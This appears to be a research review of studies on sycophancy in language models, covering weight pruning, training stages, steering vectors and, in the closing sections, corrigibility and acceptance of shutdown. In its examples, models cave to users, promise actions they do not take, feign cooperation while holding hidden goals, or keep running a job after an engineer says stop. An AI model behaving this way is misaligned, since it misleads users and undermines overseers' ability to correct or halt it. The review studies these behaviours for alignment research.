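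For each conversation, let ℓ be the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the sycophantic reply. A higher loss means a less likely reply. The gradient ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight w increases. Setting w to zero changes the weight by −w, so the predicted change in the loss is

−w ∂ℓ/∂w.

If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.5 × (−0.02) = 0.01. Removing the weight should increase the loss by 0.01 and make the sycophantic reply slightly less likely. If the gradient is +0.02 instead, the score is −0.01, and removing the weight should make the reply more likely. The researchers average this score over the pruning set, keeping the sign, and look for weights with high averages.

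A weight that supports sycophantic replies may also support many other behaviors. The researchers therefore compute the score on a second set of 512 examples, the preservation set. Half of these are general instructions with suitable replies, and half are factual questions with no user opinion. On this set, they average the absolute value of the score so that opposite effects don't cancel out. If removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.01 on one example and lower it by 0.01 on another, the ordinary average would be zero, but the average absolute value would be 0.01.

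The selection then has three steps:

1. In each weight matrix, the researchers protect the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores.
2. They rank the remaining weights in each matrix by pruning score and convert the ranks to percentiles.
3. They pool the percentiles from all the matrices, take the 1,000 highest and set those weights to zero together.

The 1,000 weights are about one in ten million of those eligible. Selecting by percentile makes every matrix contribute roughly the same fraction of its weights. This spreads the selected weights through the network by design, so their positions don't show at what depth sycophantic agreement arises.

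The score estimates the effect of removing one weight at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of removing several. If two weights are redundant, for example, removing either might have little effect while removing both has a large one. This could make the selection less effective, but it doesn't bias the measured effects, because the researchers test the model after removing the selected weights.

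For the random control, the researchers removed the same number of weights of similar size from each matrix, so the two interventions differ mainly in which weights they remove.

### Less sycophancy with new questions and wordings

The researchers tested the pruned models on new questions and on kinds of pressure absent from the pruning set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned on new questions from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

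| User's message | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | Qwen 2.5 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in the pruning set | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| More natural wording | 54.2 | 35.7 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
| Wants a particular answer to be right | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| Pushback after the model's answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| Pushback with a stated reason | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

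Removing the weights reduced sycophantic agreement and caving by roughly a third to a half in most conditions, and by more for plain pushback in Qwen. Removing random weights changed none of these figures by more than 0.5 points. The weights therefore contribute to sycophancy beyond a few familiar sentences, although removing them left much of it in place.

The models largely kept their general abilities. Across 12 benchmarks of reading, reasoning, knowledge, few-shot learning and programming, Llama lost at most 3.2 points and Qwen at most 3.7. One of the anti-sycophancy system prompts reduced Llama's sycophantic agreement further, to 21.8% in the first row of the table, but also lowered the model's MMLU score from 57.0% to 35.9%.

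### Fewer corrections from reliable sources

Next, the researchers gave the pruned models claims from sources that the prompt described as reliable. Some claims corrected the models' mistakes and others contradicted their right answers. The table gives the average change in log-odds toward the claim when it appeared in the same message as the question. This change is the gain in log-odds for a suggested answer, or the loss for a doubted one.

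| Claim | Llama, user | Llama, reliable source | Qwen, user | Qwen, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Doubts the right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

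In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a correct suggestion from a reliable source by 53% and the effect of a wrong suggestion from the user by 35%. It therefore weakened a useful response more than the sycophantic agreement it was meant to remove. In Qwen, pruning was somewhat selective for sycophancy, reducing the effect of the source's corrections by 25% and the effect of the user's errors by 42%.

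A log-odds shift of 6.14 would raise an option's probability from 10% to 98%. After pruning, a shift of 2.86 would raise it only to 66%. In Qwen, even the smaller shift of 18.72 would raise the same option to almost 100%, so a large loss in log-odds needn't mean that the model accepts far fewer corrections. But the models also changed their final answers less often in nearly every condition, including when a source corrected them. This was also true in conversations where the claim came after the model's answer.

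In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of suggested answers by 35–53% but the effect of bare doubts by only 11–17%, although the pruning set contained equal numbers of both. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the two kinds of challenge relied on partly different attention heads in the same model. In Qwen, pruning reduced both effects by about the same proportion, so the difference seen in Llama is not general.

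### Two searches with partly the same result

The second search started from updating instead of sycophancy. Its pruning set was 512 conversations in which a reliable source made the claim, and its preservation data was the same as in the first search. The table shows the overlap for each model as a percentage of the 1,000 weights.

| Selections compared | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
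| Sycophancy, repeated with new examples | 69.9 | 84.7 |
| Sycophancy and all reliable-source claims | 30.2 | 38.8 |
| Sycophancy and false reliable-source claims | 28.2 | 37.5 |
| Sycophancy and factual recall | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The overlap between sycophancy and updating from sources, relative to the first row, is 43% in Qwen and 46% in Llama. Using only false source claims made little difference, so the shared weights are probably not specific to wrong answers.

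### What the shared weights might do

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement and in-context updating share some of their mechanism. The shared part could be basic, though, because both behaviours involve adopting or doubting an option that the prompt mentions. For example, a weight that helps connect "option C" in the message to option C in the list would support both behaviours, even if it played no role in representing trust or evidence.

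The controls don't fully rule this out. The factual recall search used open-ended questions with no options or claims, so it would not have found such a weight. The few-shot learning test measured a different skill, inferring the meanings of arbitrary labels from examples, and was too hard to be very informative in three of its four cases. Both models scored 35–42% on a task with four labels, where guessing gives 25%, and Qwen scored 62% on a task with two. Only Llama's result on the two-label task, which fell from 90% to 88% on 100 questions, is clear evidence that the ability survived.

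A better control would be to ask the pruned models which option the professor named. If they could no longer answer correctly, pruning would have damaged their ability to read the claim. If they answered correctly but still did not adopt that option, the shared weights would more likely determine how much the claim influences their answers.

The preservation set contained no examples of updating from a source, so it gave the method no basis for protecting the weights involved. The loss of warranted corrections shows that the behaviours overlap by default, but a different intervention might still remove one and keep the other.

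A direct test would add accepted corrections from reliable sources to the preservation set and repeat the search. Another test could remove only the sycophancy weights that the source search did not select, which are more than 60% of the total. If this reduced sycophantic agreement without reducing acceptance of corrections, the same method could separate the two behaviors. If both still fell, the case for a common mechanism would be much stronger.

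Pruning can separate some abilities but not others. Orgad and colleagues could remove most harmful replies with little damage to other tasks, but they could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way. They also note that the method finds weights that are necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient to produce it. A model with only the selected weights left would not work at all. Intervening on the 1,000 weights is therefore effective, but most of the mechanism is in other weights.

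### Corrections backed by evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested corrections backed by written evidence rather than just a professor's name. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When a model had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. The team used four models and four data sets covering misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and algebra.

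On average, Llama 3.1 8B caved in 70.5% of cases and accepted the correction in 60.7%. When the same note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, acceptance fell to 53.9%. The other three models also accepted fewer corrections with this wording, which again suggests that the models don't give users special deference.

The team then traced which components affected the answer after each kind of message. On the questions about misconceptions, caving and correction shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most important MLP units, depending on the model, and 26 to 35 of their 50 most important attention heads. The directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of about 0.6.

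These overlaps are hard to interpret because the researchers compared conversations that had a second message with ones that did not. Whatever a model does with any follow-up message will appear in both directions. This shared part of the directions may be large, since Aamir and Bin Adil could detect the presence of pushback perfectly in models where they could hardly predict caving. The ranking of units and heads has a similar weakness because it does not distinguish components that favour the right answer from those that favour the wrong one. A component that helps select answers in general would therefore rank highly for both behaviours.

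The training results are more informative about whether caving and acceptance of corrections can be separated. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Training the model only to resist pressure lowered caving on the fact-checking questions by 32.9 points, but also lowered acceptance of corrections by 53.7 points. When the training data included both resisting pressure and accepting evidence, caving on the same questions fell by 26.4 points and acceptance rose by 0.9 points.

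Across all models and data sets, joint training improved both behaviours in nine of 16 cases. On obscure facts, it lowered caving in Llama 3.1 8B by 46.9 points and raised acceptance of corrections by 13.5 points. Qwen3 8B was the least responsive, perhaps because it initially caved in only 17.1% of cases. The successes show that a model can become less sycophantic and easier to correct at the same time, although Ma and colleagues emphasise the failures.

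They had less success with steering. They made the directions for caving and correction perpendicular by subtracting from each its component along the other. With this change, 10 of 36 settings improved correction without increasing caving, up from 5, but the best settings changed the rates by at most about ten points. Because they tried many settings, some of these successes may be due to chance.

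### Feedback and social sycophancy

If the pruned weights supported a general tendency to please, removing them should also have made the models less flattering. Shapira and colleagues tested this by asking the models for feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems, and for personal advice. They scored how positive the feedback was, and how often replies validated the user, avoided direct criticism or accepted the user's framing.

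| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly positive feedback | 49.4% | 49.9% | 42.2% | 47.9% |
| Social sycophancy in open-ended replies | 93.7% | 92.7% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 92.0% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Reversed a moral judgement under pressure | 33.0% | 28.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |

The tests showed no consistent effect, but the feedback test was noisy. Removing random weights from Llama raised the score for arguments from 54.5% to 63.6%. Social sycophancy was also so common that modestly weakening its causes might not show up in the rates. The results are evidence against one strong mechanism behind all these behaviours, but a weaker link remains possible.

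### Conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge

Researchers had studied a similar problem, called knowledge conflict, without mentioning sycophancy. In a knowledge conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a factual question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London." The model can answer from the prompt or from memory. A knowledge conflict doesn't require anyone in the prompt to believe the statement or want the model to agree.

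Early experiments found that models often kept the facts they had memorised, but this depended heavily on how the prompt presented the conflicting claim. Replacing a name in an otherwise unchanged passage may make the passage implausible. Xie and others, cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), found that models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that a coherent passage made all 31 of their models more likely to follow the prompt.

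These findings fit Shapira and colleagues' view that a user's opinion is one more piece of information in the prompt. They also show that models sometimes respond to information for reasons other than its value as evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question, Pythia 2.8B followed the false statement in 93% of cases, up from 29%. In several other models, the same kind of paragraph had the opposite effect. Changing only the form of the question shifted how often models used memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

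Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models contradictory facts about invented people, places and organisations, so that the models had no stored answer. Most models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, even though the repetition added no evidence. The same weakness may lead models to give in to a user who keeps insisting.

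In models that process both images and text, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that a small group of attention heads in the later layers pushes the answer towards what the image shows, while the MLPs push it towards stored knowledge. The heads that carry a user's opinion in Chen and colleagues' experiments could be part of a similar system that brings information from the prompt into the answer.

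However, Li and others, whose 2025 benchmark Fouilhé and colleagues used, found that a slight change in the degree of conflict between the prompt and memory can make heads that favour one switch to favouring the other. An intervention that weakens sycophantic agreement on one set of questions could therefore have different side effects on another.

The two lines of research could be connected by giving the pruned models a prompt that states that London is the capital of France, without attributing the claim to the user or a named source. If removing the sycophancy weights made a model less likely to repeat the claim, those weights would support the use of claims in general. If removing them made no difference, their role would be limited to claims that someone endorses.

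## What training changes

If caving and acceptance of correction depend on one tendency to yield, training that makes a model less likely to cave should usually make it harder to correct too. Developers train chat models in stages, and a few publish a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage, so researchers can check whether the two behaviours rise and fall together.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Pre-training on ordinary text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example replies to instructions, and preference training adjusts it using pairs of replies, one marked as better. OLMo and Tülu also have a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify.

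### Caving and repair at each stage

The researchers used 500 school maths questions and 500 medical questions. When a model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer, and when it answered incorrectly, the user proposed the right one. The user gave no support, claimed expertise, gave a reason or cited an invented paper. The user made each claim once after the model's answer and once before the question in a fresh conversation, so the rates below cover claims made in advance as well as pushback. Because the user supplies the right answer, repair here is close to acceptance of correction.

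| Model | Questions | Caving: base → SFT → preference training | Repair: base → SFT → preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 65.6% → 37.0% → 30.7% | 83.7% → 47.9% → 40.5% |
| SmolLM3 | Medical | 66.1% → 86.0% → 83.5% | 66.2% → 85.5% → 82.1% |
| OLMo 3 | Maths | 76.8% → 46.9% → 53.5% | 72.2% → 38.1% → 40.4% |
| OLMo 3 | Medical | 84.1% → 86.7% → 82.2% | 62.6% → 85.3% → 77.0% |
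| Tülu 3 | Maths | 54.6% → 27.6% → 23.0% | 66.9% → 43.3% → 73.5% |
| Tülu 3 | Medical | 61.2% → 79.6% → 69.9% | 61.0% → 84.7% → 82.4% |

Within each subject, SFT changed caving and repair in the same direction. On maths, it lowered both by 24 to 36 points in every family. On medical questions it raised both, by 18 to 24 points except for OLMo's caving, which was already at 84%. When the two subjects are combined, the behaviours appear to change in opposite directions. In OLMo, overall caving fell from 78.4% to 60.5% while overall repair rose from 65.7% to 76.4%, and the other two families showed the same pattern.

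The overall caving and repair rates are misleading because they weight the subjects differently. We can calculate from the published rates that, after SFT, about two thirds of OLMo's conversations with a right first answer were about maths, while about four fifths of those with a wrong first answer were medical. The overall caving rate therefore mostly reflects maths, and the overall repair rate mostly reflects medicine.

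SFT seems to have changed how readily the models adopt a user's answer more than how well they judge it. On medical questions, SmolLM3 accepted wrong and right corrections at almost the same rate, about 66% before SFT and 86% after. Maths and medicine may differ because a model can rework a maths problem to check the user's answer but has no similar way to check a medical claim.

Preference training mostly continued this pattern, with small changes in the same direction for both behaviours. The exception was Tülu on maths, where repair rose by 30 points while caving fell by 5. An ordinary preference stage can evidently make a model much easier to correct without making it cave more. Some of the increase may have occurred because each checkpoint initially gets different questions wrong. Repair fell back to 62.3% after the final stage.

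### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the models sided with a user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The base models did so 71–72% of the time and the final models 92–94%. Most of Tülu's increase came during SFT, and most of SmolLM3's came earlier, during an extra "mid-training" stage on reasoning data. In OLMo, SFT added 8.0 points, preference training added 2.2 and the final reinforcement learning stage added 11.7. On a third benchmark, which measures social sycophancy, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and SFT checkpoints, and preference training then changed them by at most 4 points.

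Across the three benchmarks and three model families, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models, and the researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

That percentage overstates SFT's importance for opinions because it is measured from zero instead of from the neutral 50%. On opinions, OLMo's SFT checkpoint had 85% of the final model's score, but only 68% of the final model's excess over 50%. Preference training may also have had an indirect effect through the SFT data, much of which comes from other companies' models that had gone through preference training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure this effect.

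### The direction and the word "Agree"

Yang and colleagues used contrastive activation addition on 450 opinion questions to build sycophancy directions for the base and final models. They didn't build directions for the stages between, so their results can't show when during training the direction developed. The base models already had directions that affected how strongly they favoured the user's opinion. The team also cites Moskvoretskii and others, who found that persona vectors largely form by early mid-training.

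But the base and final directions may not represent the same thing. When the researchers ranked training datasets by how strongly they activated each direction, the two rankings correlated at 0.91 in OLMo but only 0.18 in Tülu.

In the final SmolLM3 model, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.83 to 0.57, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.65. Two thirds of the test questions had the options "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree", and in half of those the user's view matched "Disagree". A vector that only promoted the word "Agree" would make the model contradict these users.

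The researchers tested this by measuring the change in log P(A) − log P(B), then repeating the measurement with the options in the opposite order. Adding the vector raised the difference by 3.5 in the original order and lowered it by 1.4 in the new one. The effect therefore depended mostly on which letter was labeled "Agree", even though the team had balanced the training questions so that siding with the user meant choosing A half the time. When they steered only the assistant's turn and not the user's message, a small effect in the expected direction remained in SmolLM3 and Tülu, and none remained in OLMo.

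The vector had clearer effects on 20 open-ended prompts, such as one from a teacher who has told a class that blood is blue inside the body. Adding it at layer 15 raised sycophancy scores, on a 100-point scale, by about 27 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu and 7 in OLMo, while random directions changed them by 4 points or less on average. Yang and colleagues argue that the problem with "Agree" doesn't affect this test, because agreeing with these users is sycophantic. But every user in the test wants agreement with something false or dubious, so a vector that made the model agree with everyone would produce the same scores.

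This uncertainty also weakens their analysis of the training data. SFT and preference examples activated the direction to a similar degree on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so the researchers infer that most exposure to sycophancy probably happens during SFT. But the highest-scoring datasets for OLMo and Tülu consist of maths problems about named characters, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who is weighing his cows, so the direction may partly represent a friendly tone or the presence of such characters. Example counts also don't capture the effect of preference training, which works on the difference between two replies. In all three model families, the preferred replies scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones.

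### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

The case against preference training goes back to Sharma and others, who found in 2023 that people and preference models often favour well-written sycophantic replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's choices scores each reply. Training then increases the reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point, π_ref. The best possible model under this objective gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* the probability

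π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β).

A modest bias in the reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and replies that agree earn 1 point more reward than replies that don't. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement to 65%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) places the root cause in the preference data and proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward:

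r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λA(x, y).

Here A is the output of an agreement detector. In the example, a 1-point penalty for agreeing would bring the rate back to 20%. But if the detector responded to all agreement, the penalty would also apply to replies that accept a valid correction. To avoid discouraging those replies, the detector would have to account for whether the user is right, or the reward for accuracy would have to outweigh the penalty.

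In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that preference training can cause caving. They challenged models on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. OLMo 3 7B caved in 12% of conversations after SFT and in 32% after preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

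In about half of OLMo's preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model caves 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on these pairs alone, its caving rate was 35%. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, it was 0.6%. They also trained OLMo with 15 different pairs of models and found that

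ln(preferred model's caving rate / rejected model's caving rate)

explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model caved.

The data contain almost no conversations in which a user challenges an answer. A search of the full preference dataset found only 11 examples of a user making a factual correction, and in those examples both replies complied with the user's request. Training apparently shifts OLMo's general behaviour, including its response to pushback, towards that of the larger model and away from that of the smaller one. Training OLMo only to imitate the preferred replies produced less than half of the increase.

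Yang and colleagues found that the same preference stage raised OLMo's caving by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The two teams challenged the model differently, which may explain much of the gap between their results. Blank and colleagues used objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", while the user in Yang and colleagues' tests always supplied an answer, often with a reason or a citation. OLMo already adopted most of those answers before preference training, so there was less room for an increase.

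The results for Tülu agree more closely. Both teams found that its official preference stage slightly reduced caving. But when Blank and colleagues replaced the replies in its preference data with ones from the two Qwen models, caving more than doubled. So preference training can increase or reduce caving, depending on the replies in its data. In the Qwen pairs, the developers preferred the sycophantic model's replies because it was the larger model, not because the replies flattered users.

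The test includes only cases where the first answer was right, so it isn't clear whether the model with reversed labels learned to recognise bad objections or just stopped changing its answers.

### Training against a capitulation direction

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the benefits of OLMo's preference training without the increase in caving. Their method, reliance shaping, discourages the model from using a chosen direction to tell preferred replies from rejected ones.

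For the run they describe in most detail, they built the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the SFT model answered an MMLU question correctly and the user then challenged it. The model caved in 2,217 and held firm in 2,489. The direction is the difference in means between these two groups, using layer-17 activations averaged over the whole second reply. It probably reflects apologies and wrong answers as well as whatever led the model to cave.

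In DPO, the training signal depends on a margin, which measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred reply y⁺ over the rejected reply y⁻ since training began:

s = β ln[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)].

Let **z** be an activation at layer 17 and **v** the capitulation direction, scaled to length 1. The method estimates how much the direction contributes to the margin as

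ν = (∇s · **v**)(**z** · **v**).

The quantity ν is how fast the margin changes as the activation moves along **v**, multiplied by how much of **v** the activation contains. Training adds a penalty of λν² to the usual loss. For example, if **z** = (3, 1), **v** = (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.2, 0.5), then ν = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With λ = 0.3, the value in this run, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108. The model can reduce the penalty by making the margin less sensitive to **v** or by representing less of **v**.

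A model might also move the same information to a new direction that the penalty doesn't cover. The researchers therefore recalculated **v** every ten training steps, using the original conversations.

With this penalty, OLMo's caving rate stayed close to its level after SFT, while its average score on six capability benchmarks was about the same as with ordinary preference training. Results were similar in OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B. Removing suspicious training examples worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces caving only by making the model learn less of everything. This fits Blank and colleagues' finding that no small group of examples is responsible for caving.

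After training, the model still represented the difference between caving and holding firm. The original direction separated scripted examples of the two with an AUROC of 0.931, down from 0.981, and a newly trained probe separated them perfectly. The penalty seems to have left this distinction in the model's activations while preventing preference training from strengthening caving.

These tests don't measure whether the trained model still accepts valid corrections. Fel and colleagues measure sycophancy as the share of answers that change after a challenge, so a model that never changed its answer would get the best score. Capability benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, don't measure how a model responds to correction either. Since the direction comes only from conversations where the first answer was right, it might represent changing an answer in general, giving up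 a right answer, or some combination.

To help answer the question, researchers could give the same checkpoints (the SFT model, the ordinary preference-trained model and the shaped model) questions they get wrong, then supply the right answers. If ordinary preference training increased both caving and repair, and the penalty prevented both increases, the penalty would probably be acting on a general tendency to yield. If the penalty prevented only the increase in caving, it would have separated the two behaviours.

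### Rewarding resistance and acceptance together

A more direct approach is to train a model on both behaviours, as Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal did in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They generated branching dialogues between models, then used preference training to favour accepting persuasion that led to a right answer and resisting persuasion that led to a wrong one. Training on only one behaviour made the model worse at the other, and training on both gave the best overall results on a mixed test.

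The training experiments by Ma and colleagues showed the same contrast, although joint training did not always improve both behaviours. Shapira and colleagues found that their pruning weakened useful updating, and therefore call for training that specifically targets unwarranted deference.

Success would show that a model can learn to treat right and wrong corrections differently, but not that the original model used separate features for them. Suppose a model gives every correction a credibility score and accepts those above a threshold. Scores for wrong corrections are normally distributed around 0 and scores for right ones around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if training changes either the threshold or how well the scores separate right corrections from wrong ones.

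| Model | Average score of right corrections | Threshold | Caving | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| Better judgement | 2 | 1 | 16% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold makes both behaviours more common. Better judgement halves caving and increases repair, even though the model still makes both decisions by comparing one score with one threshold. Most of the changes during SFT in the three open families look like threshold shifts, whereas the change from Tülu's preference training on maths looks more like better judgement.

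Failure would be just as hard to interpret. A model may have separate features for sycophantic agreement and acceptance of correction but lack the knowledge to tell which corrections are right, or the training examples may not teach it when to use each feature.

To find out what changed inside the model, researchers would need to test the same model before and after balanced training. They could steer against caving at both checkpoints and measure repair each time. If steering reduced both caving and repair before training but only caving afterwards, training would have separated mechanisms that were originally linked. If it reduced only caving at both checkpoints, the mechanisms would already have been separate before training. Tülu's public SFT and preference-trained checkpoints would suit this test because repair on maths rose sharply between them.

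## From factual correction to corrigibility

The experiments so far mostly test factual answers. Their results may not carry over to corrigibility, which concerns an AI system's goals and conduct.

Suppose a model summarises a contract and gives the wrong deadline. A stranger points to the clause with the right date. The model should change its answer, because the clause is good evidence whoever points it out. Now suppose a company's coding agent, a model that can run commands by itself, is halfway through copying a database when the engineer in charge tells it to stop. The agent has good reason to think that stopping is a mistake. A corrigible agent stops anyway, and it can say that it disagrees.

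In the contract example, the speaker's position matters only as a clue to whether the speaker is right. In the database example, the engineer has the authority to stop the job even if she is wrong about databases, while a stranger with a better argument does not. *OPIUM* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of corrigibility by specifying that the correction comes from "an external operator".

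A model that accepts a factual correction stops disagreeing, whereas a model that agrees sycophantically hides its disagreement. A corrigible agent does what the engineer says but doesn't have to agree with the engineer.

None of this rules out shared mechanisms. In all these situations, the model has to work out what someone wants from it and give that some weight. The overlap that Shapira and colleagues found between deferring to users and updating from reliable sources might extend to following instructions, or it might be limited to claims.

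### A corrigibility vector

Panickssery and colleagues built a corrigibility vector for Llama 2 with the same method as their sycophancy vector, using 290 pairs of answers instead of 1,000. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, with the options "Yes, I consent to this change" and "No, I don't consent to this change". In a blog post about the work, co-author Alex Turner gives another example, in which the model can accept or reject a new core goal that is as helpful and as dangerous as its current one.

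The team also built a separate vector for accepting shutdown. The table gives the results for both, with a multiplier of 1.

| Measure | Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the corrigible answer | 7B | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the corrigible answer | 13B | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Corrigibility of free-form answers, rated 0–10 by GPT-4 | 7B | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
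| Probability of accepting shutdown | 7B | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Probability of accepting shutdown | 13B | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Acceptance of shutdown in free-form answers, rated 0–10 by GPT-4 | 7B | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |

On multiple-choice questions, the corrigibility vector worked much better than the sycophancy vector, which did not raise sycophancy when added. A system prompt describing the 13B model as always willing to be changed by its "human user" raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the corrigibility vector raised it further to 0.93. Under a prompt that told the model never to let its user change it, adding the vector had little effect, raising the probability from 0.53 to 0.59.

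The wording of that prompt implies that any user is entitled to change the model. The instructions for the GPT-4 rater also mention "human feedback" without specifying who gives it, and the slang question identifies the speaker only as "we". A vector built from such questions could represent going along with whoever is speaking, which is closer to sycophancy than to corrigibility. Turner warns that calling it a "corrigibility vector" doesn't guarantee that it produces the kind of corrigibility the researchers intended.

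Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, chose corrigibility as one of the three most steerable behaviours and found that steering it also made models comply with more harmful requests. Ablating one direction from the steering vector removed most of this effect. The same happened with vectors for power-seeking and self-awareness, so the effect isn't specific to corrigibility.

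### Saying yes and doing it

Consent questions measure only what a model says, because nobody then makes the proposed change. A commenter on Turner's post imagined a model with hidden goals that accepts every proposed change to look cooperative while it waits for a chance to act. A model's words and conduct can also differ without hidden goals. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a model that promises "I will read each file manually" and then hands the files to a batch tool. The paper classes this as a form of sycophancy, because the model says what the user wants to hear. If that is right, making a model more sycophantic could raise its score on consent questions without making its conduct more corrigible.

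When the engineer tells the coding agent to stop, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The agent says it agrees | The agent says it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | "You're right, I've stopped." | "I think this is a mistake, but I've stopped." |
| The agent continues | "You're right, I'll stop," but the job keeps running | "No, I'm going to finish." |

Consent questions contrast only the top left cell with the bottom right. Suppose a model has a direction **c** for complying and a direction **a** for expressing agreement. The corrigible answers would average **c** + **a** and the others −**c** − **a**, which gives the vector

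(**c** + **a**) − (−**c** − **a**) = 2(**c** + **a**).

The vector doesn't separate **a** from **c**, and it might contain only **a**, because the model takes no action after answering. With equal numbers of examples from all four cells, we could instead subtract the average for continuing from the average for stopping. Agreement would cancel, leaving 2**c**.

This also affects comparisons with sycophancy. In the earlier illustration, the vector for sycophantic agreement was proportional to **a** − **t**, where **t** is a direction for giving a true answer. If **a**, **c** and **t** are perpendicular and equally long, **a** − **t** has a cosine of 0.5 with **c** + **a** but 0 with **c**. A moderately high cosine between a sycophancy vector and a vector from consent questions could therefore arise simply because both contain the agreement direction **a**.

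Questions such as "Do you object to this change?", to which the corrigible answer is "No", would separate corrigibility from the word "yes" but not from a general tendency to sound cooperative.

### A feature for agreement in both lists

There is some evidence that agreement does appear in both kinds of vector. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, built vectors for corrigibility, sycophancy and three other behaviours in Llama 3 8B, using only 50 pairs of examples for each. Because vectors built from so few examples are noisy, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split each vector into features with written descriptions, and GPT-4o-mini judged from the descriptions which features were relevant. They subtracted the irrelevant ones and added relevant ones that the 50 pairs had missed:

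v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful.

GPT-4o-mini classified 14 of the original features as relevant to corrigibility and 108 as irrelevant. The researchers added six more features, then tested the vectors on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | Original vector | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 88% | 86% | 98% |
| Sycophancy | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 72% | 78% | 88% |

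The corrigibility result is weaker than it looks. Llama already gave a corrigible answer to 44 of the 50 questions, and the refined vector added only five. The researchers also tried 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃, apparently on the same questions, and 98% was the best score.

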